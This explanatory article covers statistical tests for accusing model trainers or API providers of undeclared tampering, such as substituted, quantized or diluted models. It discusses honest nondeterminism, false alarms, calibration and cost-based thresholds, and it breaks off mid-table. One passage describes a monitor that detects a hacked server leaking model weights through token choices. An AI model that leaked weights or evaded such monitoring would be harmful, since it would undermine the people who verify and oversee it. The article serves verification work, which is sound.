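# Statistical tests for accusing a model trainer or provider of tampering

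## The decision to be made and the two ways to get it wrong

A statistical test for tampering is a rule for deciding, from a sample or partial re-run of an AI computation, whether whoever did the work followed the agreement. Companies often hire others to train models for them, and most people use large language models through a service that someone else runs. The *trainer*, who produced the model, or the *provider*, who runs it for customers, may save money by departing from the agreement, and customers will rarely notice. *Tampering* here means any undeclared departure from the agreed model, data, numerical precision or procedure, whatever the motive. A *verifier* checks for it by repeating some of the work and comparing the results, but the verifier's numbers usually differ slightly from the reported ones even when nobody has done anything wrong.

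### Why honest runs disagree, and when they need not

Computers store the numbers inside a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of adding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on which addition routine, or *kernel*, a graphics processor (GPU) runs. That varies with the chip, the software version and the number of requests being processed together (the *batch size*), which changes with the load on the server. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but a language model writes one word-piece (a *token*) at a time, and a single different token can change the rest of the answer. In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and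 colleagues, 2025), 1,000 runs of the same prompt through the same software gave 80 different answers, although the model always took its most probable next token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the type and number of GPUs and the batch size changed.

This variation has specific causes that engineers can often control. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on ordinary serving software and got outputs identical to the last bit after fixing the chip model, the weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the batch size. The exceptions came from kernels that use *atomic additions*, which add contributions in whatever order the processor's cores finish. According to *Detent* (2026),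 the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have modes that remove the dependence on batch size. The developer DeepSeek describes deterministic kernels for both training and serving in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Identical results are harder to get across different chips, but Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made a model's linear layers agree exactly across three generations of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of addition.

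Where both parties can hold all these things fixed, the verifier needs no statistics, because any mismatch shows that the declared computation did not produce the reported result. A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since an unrecorded software update would also cause one. Cankaya found differences of 1 to 5% in a model's internal values between two versions of NVIDIA's software. Training is harder to reproduce, because the step that computes how to adjust the weights still uses atomic additions in some common kernels. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, replicated training exactly across three types of GPU by computing at higher precision and having the trainer share its rounding decisions, but their largest model had 117 million parameters. Many services run on mixed hardware with private kernels, and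 their operators may decline to record or disclose the batch sizes. For these services, the verifier has to tolerate some discrepancy and decide how much.

### The trainer's case and the provider's case

Training adjusts a model's weights over many thousands of steps, each computed from a small batch of data. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid final weights, so a verifier gains little by training a second model from scratch and comparing the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a scheme for checking short stretches of training instead. The trainer saves the state of the model at intervals (the *checkpoints*) and commits to them before learning which ones the verifier will pick. The verifier restores one checkpoint, repeats the steps of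 the *segment* that follows with the same data in the same order, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's next checkpoint.

A trainer who wants to save computation can skip part of each batch, reuse old updates, or work at lower precision than agreed. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, test all of these, along with altered training data and small changes to each update that shift chosen predictions but barely affect the model's benchmark scores. Nguyen and colleagues also test mislabelled data, updates with their signs reversed, and an invented record of training that never took place.

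In the provider's case, the model is already trained, and the verifier's options depend on what the provider discloses. If the provider shares the random seed it used to sample tokens, the verifier can repeat the sampling, token by token, on a trusted copy of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues do. If the service returns only text, the verifier can collect a sample of answers and test whether the advertised model would plausibly have produced them. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by scoring how improbable each answer is under a local copy of that model.

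The most common worry is that a provider serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises, such as an older release, a smaller sibling, or a *quantized* copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes why this tempts resellers, who can still charge the advertised model's rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes *substitution*, which affects all requests, from *dilution*, which affects only a fraction of them and is harder to catch. A provider may also alter the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Karvonen and colleagues count an undeclared temperature as a departure, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves it out because it earns a reseller nothing when customers pay by the token. The agreement between the parties has to settle whether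 such a change counts, since a statistical test cannot.

### The test and its two errors

The *null hypothesis* is that the trainer or provider complied, and that any difference between the reported result and the verifier's own is harmless numerical noise. The *alternative hypothesis* is that the trainer or provider tampered. The verifier computes a *discrepancy score* that increases with the difference, such as the distance between two sets of weights or the average disagreement over a few hundred tokens. The distribution of scores from compliant runs is the *honest baseline*. The verifier sets a *threshold* and raises a *flag* when the score exceeds it. An *accusation* is a charge that somebody makes after reviewing the flag.

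*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares making compliance the null hypothesis to a presumption of innocence: the auditor bears the burden of proof, and the audited party has no incentive to volunteer evidence. One could instead swap the hypotheses and make the provider prove compliance. As long as compliance is presumed, a score below the threshold means only that the verifier failed to show noncompliance, perhaps because the test was weak, and does not certify anyone as honest.

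The test can flag an honest party, which is a *false alarm*, or pass a dishonest result, which is *missed tampering*. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the test flags a party who complied. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call *power*, is the probability that it flags a given kind of tampering, so the probability of a miss is one minus the detection rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both requires a better score or more evidence.

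The two errors harm different people, and a false alarm harms the honest trainer or provider. Under the protocol of Su and colleagues, a trainer is paid only if every segment in the sample passes, and otherwise may lose a deposit. Honest work failed their check in fewer than 0.5% of cases when the training setup stayed fixed, and in up to 1.1% when they reused a threshold on other datasets or hardware. A provider can also lose contracts and reputation, and suspicion alone does some of this damage. In September 2025, after its Claude models had been giving poor answers, the AI company Anthropic stated in *Model output quality* (2025) that bugs were responsible and that it never degrades quality on purpose. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) still remarked on the harm to its reputation for reliability. A test that caught those bugs would have been right to flag the service for departing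 from what customers were paying for, but a charge of deliberate cost-cutting would have been wrong. The following spring, there were six more weeks of complaints, about the company's coding tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was changes to the product around the model. The model's weights and the programming interface were unaffected, so an accusation of swapping the model would have been false.

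Failing to detect tampering hurts the customer, who may never find out. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers examined. Of 24 reseller endpoints, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. The paper rightly does not infer intent from a mismatch. It also reports that the code behind 187 academic papers used such services, so the harm extends to readers who never bought anything. When a model's trainer is the one tampering, the test may miss a hidden behaviour that the trainer planted and ordinary benchmarks do not reveal.

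### A standard example

A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that tampering shifts the mean to μ without changing the spread. Large μ stands for blatant tampering, or for a verifier with plenty of evidence. If the threshold is τ, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(τ)  and  detection rate = 1 − Φ(τ − μ),

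where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches about 75% of tampering with μ = 3, since the threshold then lies 0.67 standard deviations below the centre of the tampered scores. With μ = 1 it lies 1.33 above the centre and catches only about 9%.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, μ = 3 | Detection rate, μ = 1 |
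|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 39% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 26% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 2% |

The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Each column of detection rates gives points on one such curve. A useless test, whose scores don't depend on tampering, follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, while a good test's curve rises steeply from the origin. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A test with a high AUC can still miss many cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low. With μ = 3, for example, the AUC is 0.98, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the test misses a quarter of the tampering.

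So a detection rate is meaningful only if one says which tampering it refers to. *API-TAIL* simulated a provider who mixes answers from an older model of the same size into those of Qwen3.8-27B. With 200 short answers, the test caught the provider 9% of the time when 5% of the answers came from the older model, 33% when 10% did, and 73% when 25% did. Doubling the sample to 400 raised the detection rate for the 10% substitution to 62%. On 17 real endpoints that appeared to serve the model honestly, the test's highest false-alarm rate was 3.5%. Two rival methods had false-alarm rates of 0.5% or less but never detected the 10% substitution, so a low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a test is useful.

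### What a p-value does not say

Verifiers often report a *p-value*, the probability that an honest party would produce a score at least as high as the one observed. In the standard example, a score of 2.33 has a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is calculated assuming the party is honest, so it cannot by itself give the probability that the party is honest. That probability also depends on the *prior*, the probability of tampering before anyone saw the score. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the party is 99% likely to be guilty.

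If 10 of 1,000 providers tamper, all with μ = 3, a test that flags every score above 2.33 catches seven or eight of them. It also flags about 1% of the 990 honest providers, or about ten, so only 43% of the flagged providers are guilty. With the same 1% false-alarm rate, that share rises to 89% if 100 of the 1,000 tamper, and falls below 10% if only 10 tamper and their tampering is faint (μ = 1).

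A score that only just reaches 2.33 is even weaker evidence, because the flagged group also includes scores of 4 and 5, which hardly any honest provider produces. At exactly 2.33, with μ = 3, the observation is about 12 times more probable under tampering than under honesty. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after the test. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 12 to 99, an 11% probability of guilt. The likelihood ratio at this score never exceeds 15, whatever the value of μ, so even a verifier who thought tampering as likely as not beforehand should end at no more than 94%. With μ = 3, that verifier would need a score of about 3.03, or a p-value near 0.001, to be 99% sure. A verifier who began at 1% would need a p-value of about one in 400,000 to be as sure.

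## Decide what counts as honest and measure the false-alarm rate

The standard example assumes that the distribution of honest scores is known. A real verifier has to measure it by running the declared computation honestly many times and recording the scores. The verifier must first decide which ways of running it count as honest. An agreement may specify the model and its precision but leave open the type of GPU, the number of chips that share the work, the software libraries and the service's default settings, any of which can change the scores. The accuracy of a false-alarm rate therefore depends on which honest deployments the verifier measured and how much data it collected from each.

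### One threshold for several honest deployments

A null hypothesis is *simple* if it specifies a single distribution of scores and *composite* if it covers several. "Compliant, on any approved GPU" is composite, so the test has a separate false-alarm rate for each approved GPU. A promised rate of 1% should mean that none of these rates exceeds 1%.

Suppose that half of the honest providers in the standard example use an older GPU. Its rounding differs more from the verifier's, so these providers' scores have mean 1 instead of 0. The detection rates below are for a provider on the newer GPU whose tampering raises its mean score to 3.

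| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms, newer GPU | False alarms, older GPU | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer GPU only | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Both, pooled in equal parts | 3.08 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 47% |
| Whichever GPU gives more false alarms | 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 37% |

A verifier who calibrates only on newer GPUs will report a false-alarm rate of 1% but flag 9% of the honest providers who own older ones. Pooling scores from both groups brings the average rate to 1%, but nearly all the remaining false alarms fall on owners of older GPUs. Calibrating for the worst-placed honest group keeps the rate at or below 1% for every group, but halves the detection rate. In general, adding an unusual deployment to the baseline reduces false alarms for its honest users but makes all tampering harder to detect.

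The agreement has to settle which deployments count as honest before anyone calculates a score, just as it does with the temperature setting. Deterministic software doesn't remove every difference between honest deployments. Cooper and colleagues point out that kernels that remove the effect of batch size on one type of GPU still give different results on another. Deployments can also differ in how they format the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services for the model Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy and found that three diverged more than the other two. Two of those three were using an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text). A customer might consider that a defect or might not care.

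### DiFR and the cost of a wide baseline

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues measured this trade-off on real serving software. Their test exploits the way language models choose tokens. At each step the model gives every possible token a number, its *logit*, which is higher for likelier tokens. Common serving software then adds random noise to each logit, multiplied by the temperature, and outputs the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. If the provider discloses the random seed, the verifier can generate the same noise. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, in one pass instead of one per token, and computes at each position

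token score = highest total − total of the token the provider returned.

The score is 0 when the two parties agree, as they usually do. Suppose they disagree, and the verifier computes a total of 9.42 for its own token and 9.40 for the provider's. The score is the difference, 0.02, and rounding could easily have reversed the order. If the provider's token had a total of only 6.10, the score would be 3.32, which rounding rarely explains. A token that the sampling settings should have excluded would score infinity, so the test caps the scores before averaging them over a batch of tokens.

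The honest configurations all used 16-bit precision and the same sampling settings. The reference configuration ran the serving program vLLM on one H200 GPU. The others split the model across four H200s, used one or four of the older A100s, or replaced vLLM with the HuggingFace library. The experimenters compared these with deliberate departures, including weights rounded to 4 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, a wrong seed, and an 8-bit *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts in each configuration, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper describes this as about a million tokens per configuration, but many answers were shorter than 512 tokens, and its score tables cover between 380,000 and 810,000 tokens.

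For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 were enough to detect an 8-bit cache. Widening the baseline to all honest configurations made almost no difference. Detection was harder on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, followed in brackets by the AUC over false-alarm rates below 1% only, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

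| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 (0.79) | 0.83 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.50) |
| 300 | 0.999 (0.98) | 0.92 (0.59) | 0.56 (0.50) |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.72) | 0.62 (0.50) |
| 3,000 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.998 (0.93) | 0.70 (0.50) |
| 10,000 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.77 (0.50) |

The paper's headline claim, that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, refers to the first number. A verifier who must keep false alarms rare should look at the second. By that measure, the test needs up to 1,000 tokens to separate 4-bit weights cleanly and between 3,000 and 10,000 for an 8-bit cache, and it still does not detect the change of temperature.

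The width of the baseline explains much of this. When provider and verifier both ran the reference configuration, the test caught every departure for this model too, including the temperature change, within a few thousand tokens. Once the baseline covered all the vLLM configurations, the test could no longer distinguish the temperature change from honest variation. Adding the HuggingFace runs made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well. Only gross departures, such as 4-bit weights and wrong seeds, stood out against all three baselines. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so a rounding difference could change which sub-networks process a token. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether this or the serving software was responsible.

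They left the HuggingFace runs out of their main baseline for this model because these honest runs differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, which they judged too much to accept as noise. In the published scores, the HuggingFace runs differed by even more than the 8-bit cache. One token in a hundred scored above 2.26 in the HuggingFace runs, compared with 0.52 for the 8-bit cache and 1.35 for 4-bit weights. The runs on a single A100, which stayed in the baseline, reached 0.61 on the same measure, so applying the rule strictly would have excluded them too. The exclusion is defensible if the agreement requires providers to use vLLM. Without that requirement, a provider who served the right weights through HuggingFace would be accused because the verifier had left such runs out of the baseline in order to catch 8-bit caches.

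The paper suggests a simpler procedure for practical use. The verifier keeps one reference deployment, applies a small deliberate change to it, such as an 8-bit cache, and flags any provider who departs further from the reference than the changed version does. A limit on how much departure the customer will accept replaces the list of approved machines, and the customer can understand that limit without knowing about GPUs. The procedure doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, since an honest provider on unusual equipment may exceed the limit.

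Alternatively, the verifier could keep a separate baseline for each approved deployment and ask the provider which one it uses. This would recover the sensitivity of the matched experiments. But the verifier would need a way to check the answer, because a cheating provider would name the noisiest deployment on the list.

### API-TAIL and the worst honest case

Many more deployments count as honest when a service returns only text. The provider may have chosen its own temperature, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and system prompt, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, treats all these choices as legitimate and tests against a composite null that includes them.

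The test scores each answer by the *surprisal* of its tokens under the advertised model, which is minus the logarithm of a token's probability. At every position the model's own probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect and its variance. The score of an answer is

z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance).

An answer that the advertised model wrote should have a z-score near 0, give or take 1. The verifier then looks for the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z-scores closest to zero. This corrects for honest settings, which shift all the answers together. A substitute model still leaves individual answers that look odd at any temperature. The test statistic is the number of answers with a z-score above 3.

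To set the threshold, the auditors generated answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated many audits of 200 answers under each. For each configuration, they found the number of answers with z above 3 that 95% of the audits did not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these numbers, so the false-alarm rate should stay within 5% under every configuration in the set. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers. If z followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would contain only 0.27 above 3 on average, and a threshold of 1 would be enough. A verifier who assumed a normal distribution instead of calibrating would often have flagged honest providers.

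The paper then checks whether the rate holds for real providers. It calls an audit valid only if the false-alarm rate is at most 10% at every honest endpoint, and if this holds in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with freshly drawn calibration samples. The test met the limit at all 26 endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it, in all 20 repetitions. The highest rate was 6.9%, on long answers from a Gemma provider. This is within the limit but above the 5% the auditors had calibrated for, so even a broad set of configurations did not quite cover what providers do.

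False alarms rose more when the auditors removed the five configurations with repetition or presence penalties, which discourage the model from reusing words. The test then flagged the official endpoint of Qwen's own developer, which applies such a penalty, in 27% of audits of short answers. An audit calibrated without those configurations could have accused the developer of faking its own model.

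Protecting every honest provider from false accusations also reduces detection here, mostly because of a few unusual configurations. The auditors tried fitting the temperature by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which leaves larger deviations under repetition penalties. On long answers from Qwen, a single configuration with combined penalties then raised the threshold for all providers from 5 to 10 answers, and the rate of detecting a 10% substitution fell from 69% to 6%. With no temperature adjustment, the detection rate was zero in three of the four experimental settings. A score that ignores harmless variation therefore lets the verifier keep a broad baseline and still detect some substitutions.

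In this validation, the auditors judged which endpoints were honest from the providers' documentation and a short test of whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting, without inspecting the servers. They excluded ten endpoints that used 4-bit floating-point weights, added a declared system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The test flagged one of these, which added a system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The set of legitimate configurations includes some weights rounded to 4-bit integers, a change that Karvonen and colleagues treat as tampering. A provider who rounds the weights to 4 bits without saying so could therefore be classed as honest under one test and as tampering with the model under the other.

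### How much honest data a claimed rate needs

After choosing the deployments, the verifier has to estimate how often the test flags them. Suppose that *n* independent honest runs produce no false alarm. This does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the verifier needs enough runs that such a record would have a probability of at most 5% if the rate were *p* or more:

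(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For *p* = 1% this gives 299 runs. For small *p* the number is close to 3/*p* (the *rule of three*). Claiming a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and claiming a rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million.

Most tests produce some false alarms during calibration, and the observed fraction is then a poor guide, because a lucky verifier will see too few. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* allows for this. If *k* of *n* honest runs set off the test, the bound is the rate *q* at which *k* or fewer alarms would have only a small probability η:

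Σ (from r = 0 to k) C(n, r) qʳ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʳ = η.

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* runs out of *n*, and η is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With *k* = 0 the equation reduces to the clean-record formula. With 3 alarms in 1,000 runs, the observed rate is 0.3% but the bound is 0.77%. The next table gives the number of honest runs that support each claim at 95% confidence.

| Claimed false-alarm rate | No alarms | 1 alarm | 3 alarms |
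|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |
| Below one in ten million | 30 million | 47 million | 78 million |

A verifier who plans 299 runs and sees one alarm can no longer claim a false-alarm rate below 1%. Extending the calibration until the numbers look right would be cheating, and so would adjusting the threshold until the alarm disappears and then counting the same runs again. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) avoids the second fault by splitting its honest data. Its monitor looks for a hacked server that leaks a model's weights through its choice of tokens. The paper uses 125 honest answers to define seven kinds of suspicious event and another 125 to bound how often each occurs. Because all seven bounds must hold together with 99.5%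 confidence, each has an η of only about 0.0007. An event that never occurred in the second 125 answers still receives a bound of 5.6%. This protects honest servers, but it makes the monitor slow to notice an attacker who causes the event in, say, 4% of answers.

Even a large number of clean comparisons can mislead if they measure errors per block when the goal is set per response. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a provider ran the declared model, with tolerances for rounding. In calibration, the check wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. If the blocks were independent, this would bound the error rate at about 1.6 per million blocks. But the goal is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million. The standard proof samples 315 items per response, so if one bad item makes the proof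 fail, the same evidence supports a bound of only about one failure in 2,000 responses. A verifier relying on the count alone would need about 3 million clean responses to support the goal. Song also argues mathematically that honest computation must pass as long as the GPU's rounding errors stay within declared limits, so the count is not the only evidence.

### Calibrate the unit that will face the accusation

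The arithmetic above requires independent runs, and the components of an AI computation are rarely independent. Tokens in one answer share a prompt and a server, and each token depends on the text before it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared honest answers with a seeded replay and found that 1.65% of the tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B differed. A rule that flagged any answer containing a mismatch would have flagged 74.8% of these honest answers.

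The share of answers with at least one mismatch cannot safely be calculated from the per-token mismatch rate. The answers averaged 4.6 mismatches each, which implies a length of about 280 tokens. If mismatches were independent, 99% of answers would have had at least one, but they clustered, so some answers had many and a quarter had none. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation predicts 56%, and the true figure was 41%. Assuming independence overstated the number of affected answers in these cases. If a test's score adds up mismatches, however, the same clustering would make extreme totals more common than the formula predicts and cause extra false alarms. Treating each whole answer as one observation, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the test no longer depends on how tokens within an answer are related.

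The same concern applies to the token counts of Karvonen and colleagues. They drew each batch of tokens at random from a configuration's 2,000 answers, and they split tokens, not answers, between calibration and testing. A batch of 300 tokens therefore contained pieces of many conversations. A single 300-token answer from a customer is much less varied evidence, and the published error rates do not cover it. They also note that testing batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verifies each batch as a whole, not the separate answers in it.

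In training, the natural unit of accusation is usually a whole run. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) present a system that checks whether a trainer really added the random noise required by *differential privacy*, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any person in its training data. A secure processor recomputes a random sample of the steps that an untrusted GPU performed. To learn how far honest GPUs deviate, they recorded 32 complete training runs on one pair of machines and eight more on the pair they meant to use. After freezing the thresholds, they tested one new run and calculated that the probability of wrongly aborting it was at most 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

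That tiny number correctly accounts for the randomness in choosing which steps of this run to check, but not for how much honest runs vary. The only evidence about that variation is a single clean run, and the clean-record formula with *n* = 1 gives an upper bound of 95% on the false-alarm rate. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this run is their only false-abort estimate, and they treat the earlier runs as calibration because those runs helped set the thresholds. They also warn that the four runs for each configuration in the large set shared the same data order, and so varied less than independent runs would.

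If the accusation concerns a provider, the sample size is the number of honest providers tested. In its validation, *API-TAIL* simulated 4,000 audits at each endpoint, but it drew them from answers to the same 1,000 prompts, and repeated drawing adds no new honest providers. All 26 endpoints stayed within the 10% limit. If they were a random sample of honest endpoints, the formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than 11% of honest endpoints exceed that limit. Even this bound is optimistic, because providers often run the same serving software on the same kinds of GPU, and 26 similar endpoints provide less information than 26 unrelated ones.

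### When the calibration no longer applies

A bound on the false-alarm rate calibrated on past honest runs holds for future honest runs only if both come from the same distribution. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that the prompts, the model and the serving software must match those used in calibration. Their guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it may not hold for a particular prompt. For example, a test might have a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on ordinary questions and 8.2% on open-ended creative requests. If nine prompts in ten are ordinary questions, the average rate is 1%, but an honest provider that receives only creative requests would trigger a false alarm 8.2% of the time.

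Prompts matter especially for tests that measure how improbable the text is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model counting upwards produces far more predictable text than one listing random numbers, although both may be sampling correctly. Comparing each token with the verifier's own choice under the same seed reduces this dependence on the prompt, but prompts still differ in how often two tokens nearly tie. A verifier who picks prompts after seeing some results, or who checks only the conversations that customers complain about, is also drawing from a different distribution than the one used for calibration. The verifier can either calibrate each type of prompt separately or audit a random sample from the population used for calibration.

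A software or hardware change can invalidate a calibration without anyone noticing, and a provider may update its servers every week. Ge and colleagues recalibrate whenever the GPU family or the trusted reference software changes. After a change to the training software on the GPU, they first compare the new honest discrepancies with the old ones, and recalibrate only if the new ones fall outside the earlier range. They applied this rule to their own final runs, which used different software from the calibration. In 3,770 checks, the average discrepancy was between 0.81 and 1.23 times the calibrated value for six of the eight tasks and lower for the other two, so they kept the thresholds.

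Verifiers can look for such failures in advance by holding out entire runs or deployments, not just a random part of the data. If the baseline includes five kinds of GPU, the verifier can calibrate on four, measure the false-alarm rate on the fifth, and repeat this for each. The measured rate is often higher than the nominal rate. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, calibrated their statistical check to reject fewer than 5% of honest training runs, but the rejection rates were 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% for three kinds of model when they built the check from a new reference run. The verifier should report the rate from the held-out deployments, because an accused party may also use equipment that was missing from the calibration data.

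## Set the threshold from the costs of each error and the prior

After measuring the honest baseline, the verifier knows the false-alarm rate of every threshold. To choose one, the verifier also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does and how common tampering is. The score must distinguish tampering from honest behavior well, because a poor score misses more tampering at every threshold.

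### The best score for a given false-alarm rate

Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), looked for the test with the highest detection rate among all tests with the same false-alarm rate. Their answer, the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, applies when honesty and tampering each specify a single distribution of results. The best test flags the results with the highest likelihood ratio,

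LR(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

where p₁(x) is the probability of result x under tampering and p₀(x) is its probability under honesty. The test flags every x whose ratio exceeds a cut-off k, and the permitted false-alarm rate determines k.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio test with any other test that has the same false-alarm rate. Results that both tests flag add equally to both detection rates and can be ignored. Since the false-alarm rates are equal, the results that only the likelihood-ratio test flags have the same total probability under honesty as those that only the other test flags. But p₁ is greater than k × p₀ for every result that only the likelihood-ratio test flags, and at most k × p₀ for every result that only the other test flags. The likelihood-ratio test therefore detects more tampering, because it flags the results that add the most to the detection rate relative to the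 false-alarm rate.

In the standard example the ratio is

LR(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2),

which increases with x for every positive μ. Flagging all scores above a threshold is therefore the best possible test, and the verifier doesn't need to know μ to use it. Neyman and Pearson worked through the same case and pointed out that no single test is best if the mean might also fall. A forged training record, for instance, might agree with the verifier's recomputation more closely than real hardware would.

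Even a sensible score can perform worse than the likelihood ratio. In another of their examples, the tester has five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean and wants to know whether the spread has grown. The likelihood-ratio test averages the squared distances from the known mean. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which uses distances from the sample's own average, misses it 49% of the time.

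Verifiers of real AI services can rarely write down p₁, because they don't know what a dishonest provider would do. Even knowing which substitute model the provider uses may not be enough. In one of *API-TAIL*'s simulations, the older model Qwen3.6-27B wrote 10% of the long answers. The test detected this substitution 69% of the time when the older model ran on one company's servers, but never when it ran on the developer's own platform. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) avoids specifying p₁ by using a *two-sample test*, which checks whether answers from the service and a reference copy come from the same distribution. The lemma does not guarantee that such a test has the best detection rate. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, where the thresholds had to allow for a wide range of honest settings, an adapted version was one of the two rival methods that never detected the 10% substitution.

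Uncertainty about p₀ can also weaken the evidence. In the earlier example with two approved GPUs, a score of 3.33 is about 240 times more probable under tampering than on an honest newer GPU, but only 14 times more probable than on an honest older one. A verifier who doesn't know which GPU the provider uses should rely on the smaller ratio.

### From costs to a threshold

Let π be the prior, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a miss, and let P be the probability of tampering once the verifier has seen the score. Passing the provider then costs P × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − P) × A. The verifier should flag when

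P × M > (1 − P) × A.

In symbols, the earlier rule for updating the odds is

P / (1 − P) = [π / (1 − π)] × LR.

Combining the two gives the rule

flag when LR > [(1 − π) / π] × [A / M].

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same rule for regulators who must permit or prohibit an activity. The rule is equivalent to flagging whenever P exceeds A / (A + M). If the two errors have equal costs, tampering must be more likely than not, which is the usual standard in civil courts. If a false accusation costs nine times as much as a miss, P must exceed 90%. *Legal Probabilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) suggests that this threshold might suit a criminal trial.

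Writing K for the right-hand side of the rule, the threshold in the standard example is

τ = μ/2 + (ln K)/μ.

With μ = 3, a prior of 1% and equal costs, K is 99 and the threshold is about 3.03, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12% and a detection rate of 49%. If a false accusation costs ten times as much as a miss, K is 990 and the threshold rises to about 3.80. The false-alarm rate then falls to 0.007% and the detection rate to 21%. A customer who fears a hidden backdoor might instead judge a miss to be 100 times as costly as a false accusation. The threshold would then be about 1.50, with a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

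The next table applies several thresholds to 1,000 providers, of whom 10 tamper. It counts the total cost in units of one miss.

| Threshold | Cheaters flagged | Honest providers flagged | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, false accusation ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
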